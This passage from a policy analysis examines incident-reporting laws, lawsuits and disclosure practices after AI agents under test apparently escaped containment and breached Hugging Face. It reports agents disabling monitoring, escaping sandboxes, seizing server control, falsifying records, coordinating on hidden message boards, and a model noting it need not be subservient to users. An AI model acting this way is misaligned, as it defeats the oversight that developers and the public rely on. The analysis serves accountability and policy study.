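A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those agents were apparently doing ordinary internal work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. To qualify, their behavior would still have to involve deception and materially increase catastrophic risk. Because these reports are confidential, the public cannot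 tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also had a much lower reporting threshold than SB 53. In the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a "safety incident" could be a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The incident had to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be hurt. An attack on another company by hundreds of escaped agents would very probably have qualified.

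Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that aligned most of it with SB 53, including the definition of a reportable incident. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and requires reports to go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Even if it had been in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same arguments against reporting as in California.

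California had also considered a lower threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It defined an incident in almost the same words as New York's 2025 bill and also set a 72-hour deadline. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and its wording supports that view.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

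The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the act itself doesn't specify a deadline in days.

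The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and Meta has refused to. It sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm and run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company has two days to make its initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and the root cause.

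It is unclear whether any of these requirements applied in July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, TNW, 2026) raises the possibility that Europe's rules do not cover the internal model that did most of the work. The act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one.

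One answer to that argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, although it made up only about 5% of the agents. Another is that the Commission's guidelines treat later versions developed from the same large initial training run as one model. If the internal model shared such a run with a product on the European market, the exemption would be harder to claim. OpenAI has not published enough about the model's training for outsiders to know whether it did.

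The lack of injuries matters less in Europe than in California, because the act also counts serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code, unlike the act, lists cyberattacks as a separate category. This may mean that a company that signs the code agrees to report any serious cybersecurity breach its model causes. Or the code may only set deadlines for incidents that already meet the act's definition, in which case copying some private source code might not be serious enough to qualify. The broader reading makes better sense of the code, since a separate five-day deadline would otherwise have little purpose.

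### NIS2, a law that prescribes the stages

The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law, has no special rules for AI, but it prescribes staged reporting more precisely than any of the AI laws. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. When an incident significantly affects its services, an organisation must send a national authority or computer emergency team:

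- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, mainly stating whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact;
- an intermediate report whenever the authority asks for one;
- a final report within one month of the 72-hour notification, covering the likely root cause and the remedies.

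If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation must send a progress report instead, even if its investigation is unfinished. The final report is then due within a month after the organisation has finished dealing with the incident.

NIS2 probably did not apply to OpenAI's part in the attack. AI development is not one of its listed sectors, and its reporting duty was written for the victims of attacks. The duty concerns disruption to an organisation's own services, so it does not obviously cover a company whose software attacked someone else. NIS2 more plausibly applied to Hugging Face, if the company's hosting counts as cloud computing and falls under an EU country's jurisdiction.

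| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force in July 2026** | Yes | No | Yes, but without Commission fines until August 2 | Yes, through national laws |
| **First deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours |
| **Later reports** | Optional | No fixed schedule | Every four weeks, then a final report | At 72 hours and one month |
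| **Recipient** | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National authority or emergency team |
| **Covers a model used only internally** | Yes, if it is large enough | Much as in California | Disputed | Depends on the service affected, not the model |
| **Covers an incident without injury** | Yes, for certain deception or very large damage | Much as in California | Yes, but disputed for this attack | Yes |
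| **Public sees the report** | No | No | No | Not normally |

### The deadlines, counted from July 20

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack. The next table uses that as the date of awareness and counts calendar days. For comparison, it treats every law as if it had been in force and had applied.

| Due | Report | What OpenAI had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | NIS2 early warning | Preliminary statement, the same day |
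| July 23 | NIS2 notification; RAISE Act report | No further written account |
| July 25 | Code of practice: initial report on a cybersecurity breach | Promise of a technical report |
| August 4 | SB 53 report | Updates of July 28 and 29 |
| August 22 | Code of practice: first intermediate report, if unresolved | Black Hat talk |
| August 23 | NIS2 final report | No technical report until August 26 |
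| September 27 | Code of practice: final report, if the incident ended on July 29 | Technical report; notices to dozens of organisations |

OpenAI made its first public statement before almost all of these deadlines, so a legal duty would not have made it speak much sooner. Its technical report took 37 days, three days longer than NIS2 would have allowed for a final report. That was not unreasonable for an incident this complicated, since NIS2 was written for ordinary cyberattacks.

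The laws would have made more difference to what OpenAI disclosed. SB 53's form requires the date of the incident, which OpenAI did not give the public until August 5. The code's five-day report would have had to describe the chain of events at a time when the public had only a few paragraphs from OpenAI. A regulator could have asked follow-up questions about either report.

The September date assumes the incident ended on July 29, when OpenAI shut down the last saved version of the model family involved. If the incident also includes the wider pattern of behaviour that OpenAI was still investigating in the autumn, it had not ended, and the code would have required another report every four weeks. OpenAI's narrow definition of the incident would shorten the period in which it has to report under the code.

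The choice of July 20 matters even more. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. New York's 2025 bill would arguably have treated this as a critical failure of technical controls. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have expired on July 8, the day agents got back onto the internet and three days before they entered Hugging Face.

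Writing a report on July 8 would have required someone to explain what the agents had done, which might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the message board they did not know about. The report might still have changed nothing, because staff were treating the problem as a software flaw they had fixed, and a regulator would have had little time to disagree. SB 53 rules out this benefit of early reporting in most cases, because its threshold of injury or enormous damage is usually met only after the harm is done.

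### What OpenAI told the authorities

The public record does not show when OpenAI and the authorities were first in touch. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, without naming them or giving dates. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a summary of a POLITICO article in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That could mean that OpenAI contacted his office, or that his office contacted OpenAI after reading the news.

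There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a formal report under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Such reports are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't file one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Fifteen states formed a coalition to demand more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Some reporting duties may not apply because OpenAI never released the experimental model. The announcement incorrectly states that OpenAI "released" it in July.

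### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation by early September, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on November 16. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The claims reported so far rest on older, general laws, not on SB 53's reporting duty.

California brings one claim against OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other claim is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants court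 orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

The lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had announced its repairs, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that account is right, OpenAI's staff missed the 30-minute standard for pausing suspicious activity that the company set in August.

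The case also concerns disclosure, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

Second, the state argues that OpenAI has not disclosed enough since. Bonta wrote in the complaint that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". The main evidence reported so far is that, by the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80 (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

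The gap of more than 50 between the 80 and the 27 is striking, but it does not prove deception. The 80 are not all successful attacks, and OpenAI may have considered many of them too minor to publish or may still have been notifying the organisations involved. No AI law required it to publish them. The state's argument would be stronger if it could point to a particular statement that led people to think there were only 27. The number is still useful to the public, and it came out through a subpoena and a lawsuit rather than OpenAI's own posts.

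OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour, and pointed to its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this supports OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment more than it rebuts the allegation that the company made misleading statements. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

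SB 53 could apply to what companies say after an incident, even one they do not have to report. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the full law, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This would protect most honest mistakes in a preliminary statement, but probably not a claim the company knew was wrong.

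### The European Commission's inquiries

On August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's first statement, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a report was due on July 25, the Commission could not yet impose fines when that first deadline passed.

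By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to TNW, which cited Euronews. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, in a story Reuters also carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These inquiries may produce the first official answer on whether the research exemption covers a test that ends in an attack on a real company. If the exemption does cover such a test, the developers with the most powerful unreleased models could have no duty to report what those models do during testing, however serious the result.

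### Proposals for a wider duty

OpenAI now supports a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company called for developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly and does not require that anyone be injured. But the passage Engadget quotes proposes only a duty to monitor, not a duty to report what the monitoring finds. Two years earlier, OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, which contained such a reporting duty.

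Congress also has a bill on the subject. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes a July proposal linked to Representative Ted Lieu that would require AI companies to report technological incidents and failures to the government. It would also create a formal procedure for handling them, with responses ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off.

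Members of Congress have also written to OpenAI for answers, but Branch (2026) argued for enforceable rules in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Branch, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what to tell officials. He wanted standardised reports and a government body with clear authority to intervene. That authority matters because the reporting deadlines alone do not oblige anyone to act on a report.

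A federal law could also reduce the incident information California receives. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to send anything to California. Companies would not have to report the same event twice, but state officials would depend on the federal government to pass the information on.

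There are reasons to keep the reporting threshold fairly high. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI's search of its records by itself led to more than 100 notices, and a small office that received a full report on each might overlook the few that mattered. Newsom's office added that legislators had designed the law to be updated as threats changed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

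These are good arguments against reporting every failed escape, but they don't justify leaving an autonomous break-in at another company below the reporting threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One possible solution is to require a short notice of any unauthorised access to an outside system, and a full report only when officials ask for it. NIS2's early warning and intermediate reports already work similarly.

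### Reports the public does not see

Even a much lower threshold would not by itself have told the public more, because the reports due under these deadlines go to a regulator. Cal OES receives them confidentially, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Officials may share them with legislators, the governor or other agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The public gets an annual summary, first due on January 1, 2027, in which Cal OES must combine and anonymise the incidents. The summary may omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026, if Cal OES still considers it too small to report.

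With confidential reporting, OpenAI could have told a regulator about the Artifactory flaw in July without alerting attackers. Companies may also report earlier and more frankly if their incomplete explanations stay private. These reasons for confidentiality weaken once the flaw is patched and the investigation is finished, but SB 53 sets no point at which a report becomes public.

NIS2 offers a partial remedy by letting an authority, rather than the company, decide to make an incident public. After consulting the organisation, the authority can inform the public itself or order the organisation to do so, when this would help stop the harm or is otherwise in the public interest.

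KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent rule for a developer whose model does the hacking. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. OpenAI was not listed in July. If it had been, and had decided on July 20 that the incident was material, its public filing would have been due on July 24, the day it promised a technical report but did not say when the report would be published.

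## Whether a promised report without a date is enough

### The wording and the wait

OpenAI promised to publish more on July 21, before the public demands for detail began. It wrote in its preliminary statement that it would share details of the vulnerabilities, the incident and its findings "when our investigation is complete", but did not mention a report. Three days later, a spokesperson told Forlini that the company would publish "a technical report of our learnings for everyone" once its review was complete.

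In the next version of the promise, a post that ITPro dates to July 25 and thezvi reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it "plan[ned]" to publish the report "in the coming weeks". This gave some idea of timing, but "plan" was weaker than the "will" of the day before. In the notice at the top of its incident page, OpenAI kept the timing and went back to "will". The report came out on August 26, 33 days after the July 24 promise. Any ordinary reading of "the coming weeks" includes that date, but it would also have included a date in late September.

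OpenAI promised to publish the report when its review was complete, and only OpenAI could declare it complete. But when it published the report, it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signs of trouble. It had evidently decided that one part was ready and another was not. It could have announced that division in July and told people roughly when to expect each part.

### What accountability requires

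In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, a regulator or the press. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because an organisation can publish a great deal without giving anyone in particular the right to examine it.

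Bovens wrote mainly about public bodies, and private companies do not normally owe the public an account of their research. OpenAI fits his definition better than most companies because its agents broke into the systems of people who had never agreed to take part in the test, and because the nonprofit that controls it has a public mission.

OpenAI's promise of a report went some way towards an explanation, but it was voluntary and offered only "learnings", which is narrower than a justification of its managers' decisions. The report largely matched that wording. It described the agents' conduct at length but did not explain why staff restarted the tests on July 7.

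OpenAI's promise of a report gave nobody a right to ask questions. Legislators and reporters asked them anyway, and OpenAI answered several by referring to the promised report. Outsiders could assess only what OpenAI had chosen to show them, and until August 26 they could not tell whether the report was late.

Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of consequences. If OpenAI had published in November, or never, it would have faced bad press but no penalty under the promise. The consequences it does face come mainly from California's lawsuit, which is based on general laws unrelated to the promise.

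A date would therefore have fixed only one of these weaknesses. A company that publishes on a promised date still chooses what the report contains and still doesn't have to answer anyone's questions. But a date is the easiest of the missing elements to add, since it requires no new law or institution.

### Reasons to leave the date open

Nobody seems to have defended the missing date at length. OpenAI's own defence was that it had not finished investigating. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on July 23 that the company was "still really doing full investigation", and the facts of that week support him. OpenAI's later statements tied publication to the end of the review.

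Any date OpenAI gave for the report on July 24 would have been a guess. It had not yet shut down the last saved version of the model family at fault or agreed terms with METR and Redwood. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters, reports that by the end of the month the review had found further cases of agents breaching their containment, which OpenAI was also investigating.

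OpenAI also had to avoid exposing flaws vendors had not yet fixed, but that danger had largely passed by the end of July. People whose accounts the agents had used deserved to hear about it privately first, and OpenAI was already notifying the owners of the services by July 28. It knew of only a handful of accounts then, so the notices could hardly have taken until late August. The far larger round of notices that OpenAI disclosed in September concerned activity the report did not cover.

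The best argument against a fixed date is that a company will publish a thin report to meet it. METR and Redwood's first draft, for example, was much poorer than the report they published after two more visits. Anthropic later blamed haste for an explanation of Claude's behaviour that it had to withdraw.

These are good reasons for not fixing a final date in the first week. By mid-August, when the outside investigators made their last visit, these reasons mostly no longer applied. OpenAI must have had a fair idea by then of when it would publish, but the notice on its incident page still read "in the coming weeks".

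### Reasons to insist on one

A company that promises a report without a date has no deadline to miss. Critics may grow more suspicious as time passes, but they can't point to a missed date, and the company can always reply that the work is still going on. Some people were suspicious of OpenAI at once. Dave Kasten, quoted by thezvi, took the July 25 wording as a sign that the company was finding something very bad.

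Most of the criticism would apply to a dated promise too. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dozens of organisations argued that the public deserved safeguards in law, "not promises grounded in goodwill". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act as a New York legislator, was glad that OpenAI had disclosed the attack but wrote that the law "shouldn't give them a choice". At a Senate hearing in late September, Richard Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being bound by a "morally binding" safety pledge backed by the White House, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

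People may also lose interest before an undated report arrives, since reporters have no particular day on which to ask for it. That did not happen with OpenAI, because attention to the attack grew through the autumn. Meta's case is more worrying because the company has apparently never published the fuller account it promised.

Leaving the date open also lets a company publish when it suits the company. OpenAI published its report two days after a deadline that members of Congress had set for answers, and eight days before it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. There is no evidence that it timed the report around either event, and publishing before a major launch was arguably responsible. But if OpenAI had announced the date in advance, there would be little reason to wonder about the timing.

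A company can fail to disclose much more than a report's date, as OpenAI did after its agents set up a message board on a German wiki. Outside researchers published their findings on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had found that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Blumenthal wrote that the researchers' evidence suggested OpenAI had known by June.

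If either account is right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki when it published its technical report. It could omit the wiki without breaking its promise because it had never specified what the report would cover. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face incident had required a conventional security response. The Next Web accepted this distinction. Still, a reader trying to understand how agents used one improvised message board would probably have wanted to know about another.

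Days later, on September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced the same group of agents to simple text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages while working together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents had also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries and one user's access key in a public log.

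### What outside pressure obtained

The people who pressed OpenAI for information wanted different things. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for more detail about the attack and wanted the public to see how AI companies use their own models internally before any product exists. John Schulman wanted a transcript. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' records so that researchers everywhere could study them.

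On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the agents in real time. They set no deadline, but the committee's Democrats announced that the two wanted the briefing as soon as possible.

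On August 10, Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent a much more demanding letter, asking OpenAI to release the logs and answer 23 questions by August 24 (Office of Congressman Casar, 2026). Several questions went beyond the events of July, including how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The last question was what the company still did not know.

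MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a separate coalition had asked the executive branch for an independent federal investigation, supported by independent auditors, into both the breach and the adequacy of existing reporting mechanisms. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the coalition.

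In September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with 16 detailed questions and a request for documents. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

| Who asked, and when | What they wanted | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
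| Toner, July 24 | More detail, and a view of companies' internal use of AI | None | Technical report; six short reports on other behaviour in September |
| Schulman, July 24 | A detailed transcript | None | Short extracts from the agents' reasoning |
| Delangue, July 25 | The agents' records | None | OpenAI had not released them by September 2 |
| Ogles and Ramirez, July 31 | A briefing | "As soon as possible" | No briefing publicly known |
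| Carson and Steinhauser's coalition | An independent federal investigation | None known | None of this kind publicly known |
| Casar and 28 others, August 10 | The logs and 23 answers | August 24 | A partial reply on August 31, without the logs |
| Casar, September 2 | The remaining answers | September 15 | No reply publicly known |
| Blumenthal, September 9 | Answers on the audit and on other incidents | September 24 | No reply publicly known |
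| Hawley, September 9 | 16 answers and documents | October 1 | A hearing on September 30; no reply publicly known |

The evidence does not support the conclusion that the August 24 deadline produced OpenAI's August 26 report. OpenAI had committed to publishing more before any of these people wrote. Its report came out on the same day as METR and Redwood's, ten days after those investigators' last visit, which explains the timing at least as well as the deadline does. The pressure may have made the report longer or franker, but nobody outside the company can tell.

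Casar dates OpenAI's reply to the House members to August 31, a week after the deadline, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives September 2, the day Casar responded. The company referred the members to its Black Hat talk, its blog post, METR and Redwood's investigation, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog. These sources answered some of the members' questions, particularly about when the agents had reached the internet and when OpenAI had found out.

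In his response, Casar listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The company had neither confirmed nor denied a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. It had not said how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework before the test began. It had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, although a footnote in its reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". It also had not named any government agency it had shared information with.

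OpenAI responded to the senators in the same way. A spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had carried out an extensive investigation and "published a detailed report", according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Here the promised report began to undermine accountability in Bovens's sense, because OpenAI had decided what the report would cover and then used it to answer people who were asking about something else.

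Anthropic was no more forthcoming with the logs than OpenAI. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Congressman Casar, 2026), Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment. Both companies turned down a request from members of Congress, which they could do because a letter from individual members has no legal force.

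Unlike a promised report without a date, a subpoena sets a deadline. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, issued one to OpenAI on October 1. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into the dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies pose to consumers. Six weeks later, Bonta's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents. House members had asked on August 10 how often such incidents happen, and this figure was the closest thing to an answer that the public had received.

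### How earlier promises turned out

OpenAI kept at least one undated promise in 2026. On September 5, after the wiki came to light, it promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, again "in the coming weeks". *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did so within 12 days. In the accompanying post, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

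One of the six reports published with the framework disclosed that an unreleased version of Astra had written notes to itself during training that it need not be subservient to users. OpenAI counted 27 instances. Another report described models that uploaded files to the web to have a page to cite. The earliest example dated from October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI told the public. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still choose not to disclose a case.

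In 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had 90 days to complete its first review, but OpenAI set no date for its promised update on the recommendations it adopted. The 90 days ended on August 26, and OpenAI published the update on September 16. OpenAI kept this promise, but because the promise covered only adopted recommendations, readers could not tell whether the board had rejected any. Blumenthal was still asking about rejected recommendations two years later.

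CrowdStrike made an undated promise in July 2024 that worked well. Five days after its faulty update crashed millions of Windows machines, the company published a preliminary review explaining that a bug in its checking software had let a defective file through, and promised a full analysis once the investigation was complete. The analysis came out 13 days later, on August 6, and traced the crash to one part of the software expecting 21 inputs when another part supplied only 20.

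Several things made CrowdStrike's promise easier to keep. The cause was an ordinary programming error, and the company controlled all the code involved. It also had thousands of angry customers with contracts. That September, one of its executives publicly answered questions from the same House subcommittee that Ogles and Ramirez would later lead. Together, CrowdStrike's customers and Congress were much closer to a forum than anything OpenAI faced in August 2026.

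A promised date mainly lets outsiders see when a company is late, and does not guarantee that the company will publish on time. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft of its safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. xAI missed that deadline in May, and the press reported the delay after a watchdog group called the Midas Project pointed it out. xAI published the revised framework in August. Anthropic also appears to have missed its one-week deadline for releasing a transcript in 2026.

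In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights. The average score was only a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The researchers relied on public information, so a low score may mean that a company did the work but did not report it. This makes the study less useful as a measure of safety but more relevant to disclosure. Many of the commitments were also worded so loosely that it was hard to tell what would count as keeping them.

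These cases are too few to show whether companies keep dated promises more often than undated ones, and people tend to remember the failures. The cases do suggest that a company's concern for its reputation can be enough to get a promised document published when many people are waiting for it. They give much less reason to think that this concern will determine what the document contains.

### How air accident investigators handle the same problem

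Air accident investigators also have to report before they know the cause. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country investigating a serious accident must send a preliminary report within 30 days to the other countries concerned and, for larger aircraft, to the UN's aviation agency. The country does not have to publish this report, but many do. It should publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If it cannot, it must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety problems it has found.

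The preliminary report sets out the facts that investigators have established and generally leaves the cause to the final report. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the US National Transportation Safety Board took about a month to report that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. It took about 16 more months to conclude that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its factory workers properly, but airlines could inspect their aircraft long before then.

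OpenAI was fast by this standard, so critics who contrast it with aviation have a weak case if their complaint is about speed. OpenAI's report came out six weeks after the agents' last activity at Hugging Face, and aviation investigators would have had until mid-August just to produce a preliminary report. By then the public already had Hugging Face's timeline and the Black Hat talk, which together contained more than most preliminary reports do.

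Their case is much stronger on who investigates. Annex 13 requires countries to have an independent investigation authority. In the United States, the manufacturer and the airline supply experts and evidence, but the safety board decides what to examine and when to publish. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters details of the Alaska Airlines investigation that the board had not released. In response, the board cut off Boeing's access to the information the board was gathering. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided what the outside investigators could examine and publish.

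US aviation law also addresses the legal risk that leads lawyers to advise companies to put little in writing. It bars people from using the safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts. An engineer who admits a mistake to the board is therefore less likely to see the board's conclusions quoted in court.

Some of aviation's approach would be hard to copy. An aircraft carries recorders built to survive a crash, and the accident is over by the time investigators arrive. OpenAI's investigators faced missing transcripts, agents that had been falsifying records, and models that were still running elsewhere. Publishing early facts about a software flaw can also help attackers, a risk that does not arise with missing bolts. But none of these differences is a reason for the company at fault to set the timetable.

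The United States had something closer to an aviation investigator for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board pressed Microsoft to correct its public account in 2024, but it could not compel companies to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Carson and Steinhauser's coalition was asking the same administration to investigate a single incident, a more modest step than restoring a permanent body.

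### Designs between a fixed date and none

On July 24, OpenAI could have given a date for its next update without guessing when the promised report would be published. A company always knows when it can next report on its progress, even if only to say that the work continues. Three or four short entries on its incident page during August would have taken OpenAI little effort. Such updates risk becoming empty, as many corporate progress reports are, but even an empty one gives reporters a day on which to ask why nothing has changed.

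A published scope would have been more valuable than a date, since OpenAI eventually delivered the report but left out much that people wanted to know. METR and Redwood listed the questions they could and could not examine. OpenAI could have published a similar list in July, along with any related activity it had decided to handle separately. Nobody could then have accused the company of hiding the wiki if it was listed, and if OpenAI had known about it and left it off, the omission would have been much harder to defend as a matter of classification. Some events may be too sensitive to list, but a company can usually say that another case exists without naming the victim.

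If a company gave a specific reason for delaying its report, outsiders could check whether the wait was still justified. For example, if the company was waiting for JFrog to release a patch, JFrog could confirm when it had done so. If it was waiting for a second visit by outside investigators, they could confirm when the visit had taken place. A general reason such as "the review is not complete" would be less useful because it could remain true indefinitely.

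Google's security research team, Project Zero, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a software flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2025 it has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days will end. Attackers learn very little from this, and customers know when to expect an explanation.

These arrangements work better if someone other than the company's managers is responsible for them. The Safety and Security Committee was already overseeing the review. Without any new powers, its members could have set the date for each update, approved the scope and signed any explanation for a delay. The public would still have had no right to question anyone. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators in September that companies and the government should share more about such incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on whether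 to require it.

On July 24, OpenAI could have promised an update by August 7, a dated list of what the report would and would not cover, and a reason for every postponement. It would then have had to publish whatever it knew on August 7. On August 5, it did give much of that information to an audience in Las Vegas.
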